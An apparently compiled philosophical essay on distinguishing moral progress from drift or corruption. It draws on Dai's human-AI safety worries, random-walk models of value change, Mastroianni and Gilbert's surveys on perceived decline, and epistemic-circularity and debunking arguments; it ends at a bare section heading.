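# Telling moral progress from drift or corruption when the change shaped our standards

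## The claim that human values survived earlier upheavals

Moral progress is a change for the better in what people hold to be good, right or important. Familiar examples include the abolition of slavery, votes for women and the end of duelling. But societies also change their values by accident, and sometimes because somebody powerful wanted them to, and the generations that grow up afterwards tend to find the result natural. Philosophers who study moral progress therefore have to distinguish it from drift and corruption using standards that the change itself may have helped to form.

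People who argue about the future of human values often appeal to the past, as they did in a dispute in December 2018. The computer engineer Wei Dai argued in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018) that human values may stop working outside familiar conditions. He took the idea from machine learning, where a program that has learned to recognize images does well on pictures like the ones it learned from but can fail badly on others. Engineers call the move to unfamiliar data a distributional shift, and they call an input found or built to make the program fail an adversarial example. Dai saw no reason to think human values were immune to either problem. Advanced AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development falls behind, and their values might then "give essentially random answers". It could also offer pleasures that some part of the mind cannot resist,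 or moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Rival owners of AI systems would also have a motive to change other people's values on purpose. Dai granted that new technologies would cause some of these problems without AI, but he expected AI to make them much worse.

In one of Dai's examples, a player discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. May she switch the game off? Does it matter whether she saves it first, whether she means to resume it, or whether identical creatures are running on another machine? Few people have intuitions about these questions that they would trust much. Dai concluded that people probably behave sensibly in only a small share of the situations they could meet, and that nobody knows how to identify which ones.

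Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, replied in the discussion that he fully expected quick, intuitive value judgments to go wrong in strange environments. He was less sure that explicit reasoning would, since people can notice that a case is odd and slow down. Dai answered that reasoning must also have adversarial examples, in the form of persuasive bad arguments. Shah agreed on balance, but said the case was less clear than Dai made it, because explicit human reasoning has generalized well to environments far outside the one in which humans evolved.

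Shah's reply is modest. In his Alignment Newsletter, he disagreed with Dai about solutions but accepted that the problems exist. In the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), a podcast interview from the same month, he said that people's values depend on their current environment. He gave the example of equal voting. If people could one day live as software and copy themselves, one person could make millions of copies and decide every election.

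### From past upheavals to robust values

A bolder argument lies close to Shah's remark, and it concerns values as well as reasoning:

1. The conditions of human life have changed enormously, through farming, cities, printing, broadcasting and contact between distant cultures.
2. Human values did not collapse.
3. So human values are robust, and will probably come through the next great change too.

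The conclusion may not follow, since past changes may have been slower than coming ones and Dai's worry was partly about speed. But the second premise is also less certain than it looks, and this problem is more basic, because if nobody can establish the premise, there is nothing to extrapolate from.

The claim that human reasoning survived earlier upheavals has outside support. Eclipses arrive on the day astronomers predict, and bridges hold the loads engineers calculate. Even someone who distrusts the astronomers' whole education can see whether the eclipse happens. It is unclear what could provide a similar check on values.

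The claim that values "did not collapse" could mean only that people still have values, in that they keep most promises, look after their children, and feel shame and indignation. Anthropologists could check that without settling any moral dispute, and it is surely true. But a society with thoroughly bad values could pass the same test. Slaveholders kept promises to one another and loved their children. To support the reassuring conclusion, the claim has to mean that values stayed sound, or at least got no worse. That is a moral judgment, which has to rely on somebody's standard.

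A devout villager from 1450 who visited a modern European city would find banks lending at interest, churches half empty on Sundays, and blasphemous publications sold at newsstands. She might well conclude that morality had collapsed. The city's residents would answer that her own standards were merciless to heretics and hard on women. Both would be judging by standards that fit the world they grew up in.

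Philosophers have tried to avoid this problem by starting from cases that no reasonable person disputes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Progress*, Dale Jamieson argues that any plausible measure of moral progress must include the abolition of war and slavery, the reduction of poverty, the extension of liberty, and respect for animals and nature. Several moral theories that disagree about much else can account for the values in that list, which counts in its favor. But Jamieson concedes that his choice of cases may reflect the liberal culture of his own time. Judged by his list, a hierarchical or warrior society is backward, but its members would have drawn up a different list.

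### What the words mean

Much of the argument about surviving upheavals runs together things that can come apart, so the terms need fixing.

- Value change is a change in what people hold to be good, right or important, as distinct from a change in how well they live up to it. A man whose parents thought it wrong to work on Sundays comes to think it perfectly all right.
- Moral progress is a value change for the better, by a standard that somebody still has to name and defend. Teachers who used to regard bullying as a useful part of growing up come to regard it as wrong. The standard here is that a child's misery matters.
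- Drift is value change whose causes have no tendency to make values better or worse. Two brothers settle in different towns, and three generations later one branch of the family prizes punctuality and the other an open door, mostly because of whom people happened to marry.
- Corruption is value change for the worse, typically through causes such as manipulation, self-interest or power that bypass good reasons. A salesman was once ashamed of misleading elderly customers. After five years on commission he sincerely believes that people who don't read the contract deserve what they get.
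- Value collapse is the loss or ruin of a large part of a society's values. On a small scale, picture a town where, after years of rule by gangs, hardly anyone thinks a promise binding or a stranger's injury any business of theirs. Some authors use the phrase more narrowly, for rich values that give way to simple measures, as when a school that cared about curiosity and kindness ends up caring only about test scores.

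The second premise of the three-step argument denies only collapse. A society can escape collapse and still have suffered a good deal of corruption, just as the salesman may remain a loving father and a loyal friend. And because drift is defined by its causes, it can lead somewhere better by luck, which gives no reason to expect another improvement. Hanno Sauer's *Moral Teleology* (2023) is a book-length defense of the view that social change tends toward moral improvement. Sauer accepts that his thesis requires progress to be systematic, and that pointing to places where things got better does not establish this. A simple random-walk model gives a precise way to ask how easily aimless change can be mistaken for progress.

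### New values, better compliance and fewer infant deaths

Sauer points out that the claim that American society has become less racist over the past fifty years is ambiguous. Americans may have replaced racist norms with new ones, or they may have begun to act more consistently on anti-racist values they already professed. Like the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, he suspects that the second kind of change is much more common, and that people rarely discover a new principle and more often come to understand better what an old one requires of them.

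A person who breaks fewer promises than last year has improved by a standard she already held, so nobody needs to ask whether the improvement produced the standard. But in the cases people care about, it is hard to tell better compliance with an old value from the adoption of a new one. When a society that already praised equality gave women the vote, its members may have finally complied with their old value, or they may have given the old name to a new one. Many of the men who had praised equality would have said the value was new. Better compliance is also progress only if the norm deserves compliance. Gentlemen who arrived more punctually for duels complied better with the code of honor, but few people would now call that progress. The typology by Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, therefore refers to better compliance with *valid*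 moral norms. It lists this separately from better moral concepts and a better understanding of who has moral standing.

Values and conduct can even diverge. The encyclopedia gives the example of how people treat animals. People in Western societies have come to think that animals' interests deserve weight, and many find factory farming hard to justify, but most still buy its products. Someone who measured values by behavior would miss that change, while someone who only surveyed opinions would miss how little it has helped the animals.

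Sauer also distinguishes between narrow and wide moral progress. In narrow progress, morality itself improves, meaning that people acquire better moral concepts or capacities. Wide progress includes any morally welcome social change, whether or not anyone's morality improved. His standard example is a fall in infant mortality. Buchanan and Powell would call only the narrow kind moral progress. They imagine a natural change in the environment that wipes out many infectious diseases without any human effort. The world would be better, they say, but it would be strange to call the change moral progress.

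Sauer thinks they make too much of the difference between wide and narrow progress, and some of his reasons are good. Diseases seldom decline on their own; people who cared about the sick organized the research and paid for the clinics. When fewer children die, parents and governments grow less willing to tolerate the deaths that remain, so the wide gain contributes to a narrow one. If everyone agreed that slavery was abhorrent but no slave's life changed, that would be a hollow sort of progress. Sauer also argues that critics who admit only narrow progress must apply the same standard to regress. They can hardly count climate change as moral regress, since it is largely a side effect of driving to work and running refrigerators and doesn't stem from a decay in anyone's moral capacities.

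Even if we grant Sauer the word, the distinction still matters here because defenders of the second premise so often cite broad gains, such as longer lives, more food and fewer child deaths. Those gains are real, and recognizing them as gains does not require modern values, since a villager in 1450 also wanted her children to live. But the gains alone do not show that people's values stayed sound in other respects. A tyranny with excellent hospitals might lower infant mortality every year while teaching its citizens to inform on their neighbors and despise foreigners. Sauer's causal claim narrows this gap for the values closest to the gains, such as concern for children, but it has little bearing on loyalty, piety, honesty or courage.

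### The standpoint problem

The standpoint problem is that people judge a past change in values by standards the change helped to produce. Suppose an upheaval changed a society's values, and people who hold the new values look back and approve. We can call this approval retrospective endorsement. We would expect it if the change was for the better, but also if the change was for the worse and people came to hold the worse values. It is therefore weak evidence about which of the two happened.

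Suppose an observer initially thinks a change is equally likely to have been good or bad, and that later generations endorse 95 percent of good changes and 90 percent of bad ones. Learning that a later generation approves of the change should raise the observer's probability that it was good from 50 percent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 percent. These figures are invented, but approval will shift the probability only slightly whenever the two endorsement rates are close together. Approval is informative only to the extent that later generations would have rejected bad changes.

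The standpoint problem removes one reason for thinking that human values came through the upheavals unharmed, namely that they look unharmed to us, but it gives no reason to think they were corrupted. A cook who drops her kitchen scale can't check it by weighing a bag of flour whose weight she doesn't know. The scale may still be accurate, but she needs a bag of known weight to find out. Checking values likewise requires an independent criterion, a test whose result the change did not fix in advance. Independence comes in degrees, since no upheaval remakes every standard people have; the wish for one's children to live, for example, is older than printing.

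People who claim moral decline are in no better position to judge. Someone who says that mass media corrupted us must also judge by some standard. If it is a modern one, such as privacy or authenticity, the same history may have shaped it. If it is an older one, the disapproval was predictable too, because people attached to old values tend to dislike departures from them, whether for better or worse. Sauer describes another way decline can be an illusion. In experiments by Levari and colleagues (2018), participants saw a long series of faces or proposed actions and said which faces were threatening or which actions were unethical. As clear instances became rarer, participants began to apply the label to borderline cases they would earlier have let pass, though their judgments of obvious cases did not change. Still, if members of a society tighten their standards faster than they improve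 their conduct, they can sincerely report decline even as conduct improves.

Sauer thinks the objection that judgments of progress are circular is overrated. People also judge past science by present science, he says, and have no other standard to use. He also argues that modern values replaced older ones gradually. Some people protested against the old rules, their societies tried a few new ones that suited more people, and neighboring societies copied them. On his account, the later standard grew out of the earlier one through learning and experience, so the two do not have equal standing.

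The comparison with science helps him less than he supposes, because a failed prediction can count against a theory that scientists want to be true. His story about the players is the stronger part of his reply. If values changed this way, later people have a reason to trust them beyond finding them agreeable. But a demagogue's following also grows step by step out of the surrounding society, starts from existing grievances, and is imitated in neighboring societies. Whether a given change was learning depends on what happened at the time, so later people's approval cannot establish that it was.

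## Why aimless change looks like progress from its end point

Even when values only drift, the people who end up with them approve of them. In a simple model, those people look back and see what seems like long, steady progress up to their own time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality, had a character in an early dialogue argue that if we can measure progress only by how different the past was from the present, a random walk (a path whose steps have no preferred direction) will look like inevitable progress. He repeated the argument in *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008). The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel set out the idea more fully in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025). He imagines that cultures differ in 26 respects, labelled A to Z, each on a scale from −1 to +1. One society might value racial equality at +0.8, while another puts it at −0.3 because its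 members think people ought to favor their own race. Under his Random Walk Theory, these numbers shift at random over the centuries, and people endorse whatever values they end up with. Under the rival Arc of History Theory, values move slowly and unevenly towards the best ones.

Schwitzgebel does no arithmetic with his 26 scales, but they need only a step size to become a working model.

### Building the walk

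Suppose that in every generation a coin toss moves a single value, such as how much people prize thrift, up or down by 0.1. After one generation the value is 0.1 from where it began, so the squared distance is 0.01. After two generations it is equally likely to be back at the start or 0.2 away, so the squared distance is either 0 or 0.04 and averages 0.02. After three generations the average is 0.03. Steps often cancel, but not completely on average, so the expected squared distance keeps growing by 0.01 each generation.

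The general case works the same way. A culture's values are a point with n coordinates, one for each value. In every generation each coordinate takes a random step with mean zero and variance s², where the variance is the average squared size of a step, and no step depends on earlier ones. People living at time T judge an earlier time t by how close its values were to their own. For any one value, the gap between the two times is the sum of the T − t steps in between. Squaring that sum produces the square of each step, plus products of different steps. The products average out to zero, because the steps are independent and have no preferred direction. The squares average s² each, which makes s²·(T − t) for one value. Adding up all n values gives

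expected squared distance = n·s²·(T − t).

The distance from the judges' values is zero in their own time and grows at a constant rate as they look further back. If they call values near their own good and distant values bad, the past looks steadily worse the older it is.

With 26 values and a typical step of 0.1 per generation, s² is 0.01 and each generation adds 0.26 to the expected squared distance, which reaches 2.6 at ten generations back and 10.4 at forty. If a generation lasts 25 years, the judges will find the people of 250 years ago rather backward and those of a thousand years ago four times as bad, even though no generation improved on the one before.

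But Schwitzgebel's scales have ends, and a value that has reached +1 can only stay there or come down. So over a very long time the distance levels off at the average distance between two societies picked at random, which is about 17.3 for 26 scales. The right-hand column below assumes that values turn back when they reach an end of the scale, and that a society is equally likely to start anywhere on it.

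| Generations back | Squared distance, unlimited scales | Squared distance, scales from −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 10.4 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 26.0 | 12.4 |
| 400 | 104.0 | 17.2 |

So with limits the recent past still looks better than the Middle Ages, but the remote past looks bad in a fairly uniform way.

These are averages, and how far a single history can stray from them depends on the number of values. The pseudonymous blogger lsusr argues in *The Illusion of Ethical Progress* that if ethics had only one dimension, morals would seem to get better about as often as they got worse, except in very recent history. With many dimensions, a random walk seldom returns to an earlier state, so it seems to have a direction. The arithmetic mostly supports this. Suppose values have no limits and the steps follow a bell curve. With one value, people nine generations ago are closer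 to the judges than people ten generations ago in only about 55 percent of histories. With 26 values, they are closer in about 80 percent. Over longer stretches, though, even a single value tends to produce the illusion. People ten generations back are closer than people forty back in 73 percent of one-value histories, and in about 99.99 percent of histories with 26 values.

Real values probably don't move independently of one another. People who become more relaxed about divorce, for example, may also become more relaxed about sex before marriage. This doesn't change the formula for the average, which only requires each step to be independent of the next, but it makes the climb more uneven, as if there were fewer than 26 values.

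A more serious objection is that the judges in the model treat their own values as perfect, while few people think that their society has nothing left to learn. Yudkowsky considers this reply. He is unsure of the moral status of chimpanzees, and finds it easy to imagine that a later civilization will consider them people and condemn ours for how it treated them. He concludes that this does not establish progress, and the model supports him. Suppose the judges' ideal lies some way from their society's present values, in a direction unrelated to how those values changed over time. If the squared distance from the ideal to the present values is 1, the expected squared distance is 3.6 to the values of ten generations ago and 11.4 to those of forty generations ago. These judges think their society falls short of the ideal but is much closer to it than it used to be.

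### Looking forward from the start

If people at time 0 could judge their descendants' values t generations later by their own standards, they would find them at an expected squared distance of n·s²·t, which at forty generations is again 10.4. They would see a thousand years of decline exactly as steep as the improvement their descendants see, because both groups are measuring the gap between the same two points. The villager of 1450 and the residents of the modern city she visits are in this position if values have only drifted between them.

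A generation in the middle of an aimless change, judging by its own standards, will see both what came before and what comes after as worse.

This ought to trouble anyone who extrapolates from past improvement. Yudkowsky jokes about a chart of the differences between past and present. The difference has been shrinking for centuries, so an incautious forecaster extends the line and concludes that "the future will be even less different from the present than the present." But the difference is already zero at the present and can't go lower. If the apparent improvement came from a random walk, the people who observed it should expect their descendants' values to look worse and worse to them, at the same rate that their ancestors' values had seemed to get better. They would be wrong to call that corruption, since they would only be measuring how far their descendants had drifted from them.

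### How little the appearance proves

None of this is evidence that human values drifted. The appearance of improvement, like the approval of later generations, favors one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that hypothesis.

An observer who gives progress, drift and corruption a credence of one third each might learn that the values of forty generations ago strike people today as worse than those of ten generations ago. In the unlimited model with 26 values, this is about 99.99 percent likely under drift. The other two hypotheses can be represented by adding a steady push to every value in one direction, 0.02 per generation, which is a fifth of a typical random step. Over k generations the push moves each value by 0.02·k, so the 26 values together add 26·0.0004·k² to the squared distance from today's values. This brings the squared distance to about 3.6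 at ten generations and 27 at forty, which makes the older period even more certain to look worse. Since the observation is almost certain under all three hypotheses, her credences stay at a third each, to three decimal places.

The size of the push appears in the formula only as a square, so its direction makes no difference. A push towards the best possible values produces the same curve as a push towards the worst, as long as the people at the end judge by the values they ended up with. Their approval is therefore practically no evidence of progress in the model, though it was weak evidence in the last section's example.

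The curves differ in shape. Under pure drift, the squared distance at forty generations is four times what it is at ten, whereas with the steady push it is more than seven times. A historian with good measurements of past values could in principle notice the difference. But one of Schwitzgebel's readers pointed out that a random walk may have momentum. A society that happens to have moved in some direction may become more likely to continue, perhaps because each reform makes the next one easier to imagine. A few early accidents then set the direction, and later steps entrench it. The result looks purposeful although nothing favored that direction at the outset. Schwitzgebel agreed, which is partly why his proposed test compares trends across many societies.

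A skeptic who concludes from the random walk model that moral progress is an illusion makes the same mistake as the optimist, because the appearance of improvement is equally likely whether the change was real progress or a random walk. To tell these hypotheses apart, the skeptic would need evidence that is more likely under one than the other.

### Kokotajlo's graph and Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had encouraged people to make ethical choices that would still look good after a great deal of moral progress. Some readers objected that values just follow a random walk, and that it is circular to judge the past by today's standards and conclude that today is better. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky answered that by progress he meant changes the reader would count as improvements, not whatever changes happen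 to come next. A reader might count a change as an improvement because it comes closer to an objective truth or because it results from better knowledge and reasoning. He expected most people to accept at least some examples, such as the growing acceptance of homosexuality.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, was willing to trust his own future self, within limits, because a person who thinks and learns for another twenty years will probably end up wiser. He saw no comparable reason to trust how norms change in huge populations over many decades. He answered the common objection that history shows a trend of moral progress with a graph of several random walks in high-dimensional spaces. The graph showed each walk's distance over time from its position at step 10,000. He argued that even a completely random path would look like progress when viewed from that point.

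The graph's lines should also get steeper near the end, because the graph used plain distance rather than the squared distance in the formula above. In the example with 26 values, the plain distance is about 3.2 forty generations back and about 1.6 ten generations back, so half of the apparent improvement over a thousand years falls within the last 250. People at the end of a random walk would therefore think that morality had improved and that the improvement was speeding up.

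Kokotajlo thought that norms change for reasons, not randomly, but that nobody had yet shown those reasons to be systematically good.

Karnofsky replied that he had never claimed today's society is morally better overall. He had asked readers to decide whether particular changes were progress. He thought the acceptance of homosexuality was, but not because it was the newer norm. He wrote that today "may be worse on other fronts, even worse overall". He cared what he would think after doing things he expected to improve his judgment, and did not plan to defer to his future self simply because that self came later. Kokotajlo said that he had probably misread Karnofsky. He agreed that some changes are good, but doubted that every process behind a good change can be trusted to produce more good changes.

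Karnofsky's reply does answer the objection based on the graph. A random walk in 26 dimensions doesn't undermine the case of someone who singles out one change and gives a reason for it, such as that the old laws imprisoned men for harmless relationships. Whether that claim is right doesn't depend on what has happened to the other 25 values, and an opponent can argue with it.

But his position is weaker where he offers no such reason. In his exchange with Kokotajlo, he said that by progress he meant, roughly, that he endorsed the change and would like to get ahead of more changes like it. Endorsement alone is no better evidence of progress for one value than for 26. If a society's view of homosexuality changed by a random walk, most people raised with the resulting view would still endorse it. Looking at one change at a time helps only because it leaves room to give reasons for calling that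 change progress.

Critics of modernity can use the same method. A critic may think that people now owe too little to their cousins and elderly neighbors, and call this corruption, without believing that the world as a whole has become worse. She too needs more than her own disapproval. But if she can say what was lost and why it mattered, Karnofsky has no grounds to dismiss her merely because most of her contemporaries like things as they are.

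### Most people say that morality is declining

The model rests on the psychological assumption that people rate other times by how close those times' values are to their own. Schwitzgebel thinks this is close to true by definition, because anyone who accepts the mainstream moral views of the day will regard them as more nearly correct than the views they replaced. He adds in passing that the perennial complaint about "kids these days" complicates the matter.

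The complaint is very common. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions, put to 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019, about whether other people's morality had changed. On 84 percent of the questions, a majority said it had got worse. The proportion reporting decline hardly varied with the year of the survey. Majorities also reported decline on 86 percent of another 58 questions, put to 354,120 people in 59 other countries.

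The two psychologists then ran their own surveys. They asked Americans to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different times, on a seven-point scale. In one sample of 698, the average rating was 4.91 for 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020. Both liberals and conservatives perceived a decline, though conservatives perceived a steeper one. In another study, 387 participants rated people in years before and after their own birth. The average rating was 5.05 for forty years before the participant's birth, 5.14 for twenty years before and 5.13 for the birth year. It then fell to 4.96 for the year the participant turned 20 and 4.27 for the present. On average, participants thought the decline had begun around the time they were born.

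Kindness probably has not been falling for decades. Mastroianni and Gilbert found 107 survey questions about the present only, answered by nearly 4.5 million Americans between 1965 and 2020, such as whether respondents had been treated with respect the day before or had let a stranger go ahead of them in line in the past year. If kindness had been falling, the answers should have got worse, but on average the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 percent of the variation in them. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear more bad news than good about strangers, and that bad memories fade faster than good ones, which makes the present look grim and the past pleasant. Consistent with this, participants thought that people they had known personally for the previous fifteen years had become better. They present this mechanism only as a plausible candidate, since other causes could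 produce the same pattern.

These findings are compatible with the model, even though its judges think the past was worse and real people mostly think it was better, because the two groups are answering different questions. Someone who rates how honest people were in 1990 is judging how well they met a standard she takes to be fixed, while the judges in the model are comparing standards. A woman can consistently think that her grandparents' generation was more honest and more helpful to neighbors than her own, and also that barring women from most professions was wrong. Many people appear to believe something like this.

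The choice of survey questions widens the gap. Mastroianni and Gilbert left out topics whose moral relevance had changed considerably over time, such as men holding doors for women, and topics on which Americans differed too much, such as churchgoing. This was sensible because they wanted to know whether people behave worse by agreed standards, and changing standards would have made the answer unclear. But the random walk is about changes in standards. Millions of people still let strangers ahead of them in line, yet their beliefs about God, sex or the nation could have changed in almost any way.

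A few of the questions come closer to the case the model describes, and on these the answers lean toward improvement instead. Fifty-nine percent of respondents said the treatment of African Americans had improved, 51 percent said the same for people with physical disabilities, and 50 percent for gay people. American norms changed a good deal in these areas, and we would expect people who had absorbed the newer norms to approve. But the majorities are thin, and treatment partly reflects conduct, not just norms.

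Answers to other survey questions count against the model's assumption. When some surveys asked whether "the state of moral values in this country" was getting better or worse, majorities tended to say worse. Mastroianni and Gilbert note that such questions never specified which values, so respondents may have been thinking of rudeness and lying. They may also have meant that moral values themselves were getting worse. Many people in a society formed their values decades ago or belong to groups that never accepted the newer ones. A man of seventy who still judges by what he learned at twenty will, like the first generation in the model, see the changes since then as decline, whether or not they were improvements.

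## Whether the origin of a standard disqualifies it

A man of seventy who deplores modern morals may hear from his grandchildren that he thinks so only because of when he grew up. He can say the same to them, so if the remark refuted his view it would refute theirs too, and nobody could judge the change. Usually such remarks refute no one, because every belief has a history, including the many that are true. But one version of the objection is harder to dismiss.

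### The skeptical argument

A skeptic about moral progress can start from the standpoint problem. If a change in values would have won approval whether it was good or bad, the approval is almost no evidence that it was good. She can then argue that a change that altered people's standards probably also altered which arguments they find convincing, so their feeling that the case for the change is excellent deserves the same suspicion.

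The skeptic claims that people would have approved of a bad change too. She need only mean that schooling, imitation and the wish to fit in would have made them equally content with some other, worse set of values. Her complaint is then about how reliable those processes are. She doesn't have to say what people would have believed "if slavery had been all right", which is hard to say if, as many philosophers think, basic moral truths could not have been otherwise. The philosopher Katia Vavova understands the general worry in terms of reliability in *Irrelevant Influences* (2016). She argues that learning you believe something because of your upbringing is disturbing when it suggests that you formed the belief unreliably.

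The skeptical argument differs from the genetic fallacy, which rejects a belief merely because it has a cause. A woman who believes that seven eights are fifty-six because a teacher drilled it into her has no reason to doubt it, since a teacher who drilled in fifty-four would soon have been replaced. The skeptic also claims that the cause would have worked just as well for a bad belief. Even then, the skeptic concludes only that our approval of a change is not evidence that it was good, not that the change was bad. *The Archimedean Urge* portrays much of twentieth-century intellectual history as a war between people who traced every idea to its origins and people, such as Karl Popper and Leo Strauss, who thought that doing so was irrelevant to truth and morally harmful. Neither approach suits the history of values, because the origin of a standard matters when it makes error more likely,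 but not otherwise.

### Looking at the reasons

On AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, someone asked what reason we have to think that our understanding of morality is better than it was 200 years ago, and not just different. Heck (2007) gave an admittedly "simple-minded" answer, using the example of whether women should have the same rights as men. Asking why our view is better than our ancestors' means asking why we think we are right and they were wrong, which is just asking what reasons there are for giving women equal rights. Heck thought there were plenty, and would give much the same answer about physics.

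This answer is better than it looks, because the reasons for women's equality are about women. For instance, women can run a business as well as men can, and a law that hands a wife's wages to her husband leaves her at his mercy. These reasons don't depend on how many people now approve of equality, so they remain even if the skeptic dismisses that approval.

But anyone can give this answer. Imagine a country where twenty years of propaganda have persuaded people that a good citizen reports his neighbors' private remarks to the police. If someone asks one of these citizens why this is an advance on his grandparents' morals, he can reply that the reasons for calling it an advance are just the reasons for reporting people: the police stop plots, and honest citizens have nothing to hide. His reasons are much worse than the reasons for women's equality. But the skeptic will ask how we can tell,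 if we acquired our sense of a good reason the same way he acquired his. Heck is right that we should look at the reasons, but this does not show that we are fit to assess them.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought we could dismiss this worry. If someone's reasons are good, she can consider herself lucky that her upbringing helped her see them. Vavova tests this reply with a thought experiment. You watch a short video and then read data on whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill old people, a subject you know nothing about. You find the data compelling and buy your grandmother a puppy. The researchers then tell you that they hid subliminal cues in the video for half the participants, and that everyone who saw those cues found the data compelling. They can't disclose which half you were in. It would be absurd to reply that the data show pet therapy works, so you must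 have been in the half that saw no cues. You may have been, but you now have evidence of an even chance that you misread the data, and you can't dismiss that evidence by relying on your own reading of the data.

Vavova gives no formula for how much confidence you should lose, but invented figures can illustrate it. Suppose you began at 50 percent, and that people who saw no cues find the data compelling 90 percent of the time if the therapy works and 10 percent of the time if it doesn't. If you know you saw no cues, you should now be 90 percent confident. If there is an even chance that you saw them, you should be about 63 percent confident. With a 30 percent chance, your confidence should be about 72 percent, and with a 70 percent chance, about 57 percent. So a judge who may be biased still has some useful information, unless the bias is certain and total.

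### The cost of demanding total independence

A skeptic may still refuse to trust any of our standards until someone has checked them by a method that relies on none of them. Alston (1986) explains in *Epistemic Circularity* why nobody can meet a demand like this even for eyesight.

Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. A friend can check by looking, but then she relies on her own senses. Taking a photograph doesn't avoid this, because somebody has to look at it. Arguing that the senses are reliable because they help us make successful predictions also relies on the senses, since we use them to find out whether the predictions succeeded. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. Unlike a plainly circular argument, the argument doesn't include the reliability of the senses among its premises, but people rely on it when they accept those premises. He thinks the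 same problem plausibly arises for memory, introspection and reasoning.

Alston still allows that people can know about the goldfinch. On the kind of theory he favors, a person who seems to see one, and has no good reason to think otherwise, may justifiably believe that it is there without first proving that her eyes work. She can even use many such beliefs to argue that her eyes are reliable, though that argument can't persuade someone who truly distrusts the senses. Alston says we can support any particular belief as securely as we like, but we can't also defend every premise we rely on, and then every premise of that defense.

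If trust requires total independence, we can't trust our belief about the goldfinch or our belief in women's equality. A skeptic who wants to doubt only moral progress therefore can't demand total independence.

But the comparison with perception makes the problem look easier than it is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, the philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. Alston later conceded that crystal-ball gazers could defend their practice as he had defended perception. If the ball is reliable, its own record will show that it is. But that reply doesn't help someone who wants to know which sources to trust.

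The encyclopedia also describes a case from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel that is closer to the standpoint problem. Roxanne has never checked her car's fuel gauge. She sees that it reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she decides that the gauge is reliable. It may be an excellent gauge, but she would have reached the same conclusion with a broken one. People do something similar when they rate every past century by present standards and find that morality has been getting closer to the truth.

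Roxanne could check the tank with a dipstick, but there is no independent check on perception as a whole. The same may be true of moral judgment, since any argument for trusting it as a whole will probably use some moral judgment. But historical upheavals seldom put all moral judgment in doubt. People usually argue about a particular standard, such as the importance of privacy or of obeying one's father, and they have plenty of other standards to compare it with.

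### Twins and graduate schools

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that people, himself included, should worry about particular beliefs they owe to their upbringing. He grew up in a communist home in Montreal and remained an uncompromising egalitarian. In his Gifford lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*, he imagined discovering an identical twin who had been raised in a politically moderate family and was quite comfortable with limited inequality. Cohen admitted that this discovery would disturb him even if the twin had no argument he had not already heard.

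Cohen's most telling example is from philosophy. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work because moving from Montreal to Europe sounded more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to separate analytic truths, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", which are true merely because of what the words mean, from synthetic truths, which depend on something more. At Harvard, W. V. Quine denied the distinction, and so did most philosophers of Cohen's generation who studied there. Cohen worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided that they were bad. But he could not believe that reason alone explained why the two groups of students disagreed, and he had no grounds for thinking that Oxford was better at producing true beliefs.

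Someone who learned as a child that the earth is round is in a different position. She might have believed it was flat if she had grown up among flat-earthers, but she can point to overwhelming evidence that they lack. Cohen was troubled by cases in which people keep a belief even though they must admit that their opponents' grounds are just as good. He had an argument that such beliefs are irrational, but was not sure it was sound, because we don't normally think of reflective Catholics or egalitarians as irrational. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Boot maintains that the argument is fallacious.

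Roger White's objection to worries like Cohen's is that we would end up doubting everything if we always needed independent grounds for trusting our own reasoning. Vavova replies that White considered only a harsh form of the demand, on which you must lose confidence unless you have good independent reason to think you are reliable. She defends a more modest form, on which you must lose confidence to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. The modest demand requires the person who bought the puppy to lose confidence, but not the birdwatcher.

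It also applies to Cohen. Setting aside his view of the distinction, he thought the two universities equally good. Their students reliably came away with opposite views, so at least one university was misleading its students, and it could as easily have been his. Vavova suggests that he would have been in a better position to keep his view if he had known that Quine was very charismatic and Oxford's A. J. Ayer a total bore, because charm would then have been a likelier explanation of what people believed at Harvard.

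Attitudes to homosexuality are a real example. *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, on the Blog of the APA, cites a 2020 Pew Research Center survey in which 94 percent of respondents in Sweden, but only 7 percent in Nigeria, said that society should accept homosexuality. Many Swedes and Nigerians would presumably hold the opposite view if they had grown up in the other country. Swedes who think their view is right need a reason that does not simply assume that it is.

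The post discusses two ways of finding one. Bernard Williams called the first a theory of error, which explains where the other side went wrong. For example, opponents of homosexuality often argue that it is unnatural and therefore immoral. But homosexual behavior is common in other species, and dental anesthesia is unnatural without being immoral. This reply relies on zoology and on the opponents' own acceptance of dental anesthesia, neither of which came from Swedish liberalism. It works only against the argument from unnaturalness and doesn't answer an appeal to scripture.

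Nicholas Smyth suggests comparing the conditions in which values arise. Support for tolerance and equal opportunity is stronger where people are materially secure, educated and well informed about one another. We don't expect poverty and ignorance to produce better mathematics, so we have little reason to expect them to produce better morals. This is some evidence for those values, but an opponent can answer that comfort makes people selfish. An opponent can also answer that schools teach values less impartially than they teach algebra, so better-funded schools in a corrupt society would spread its corrupt values more effectively.

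### Lewis's measuring rod

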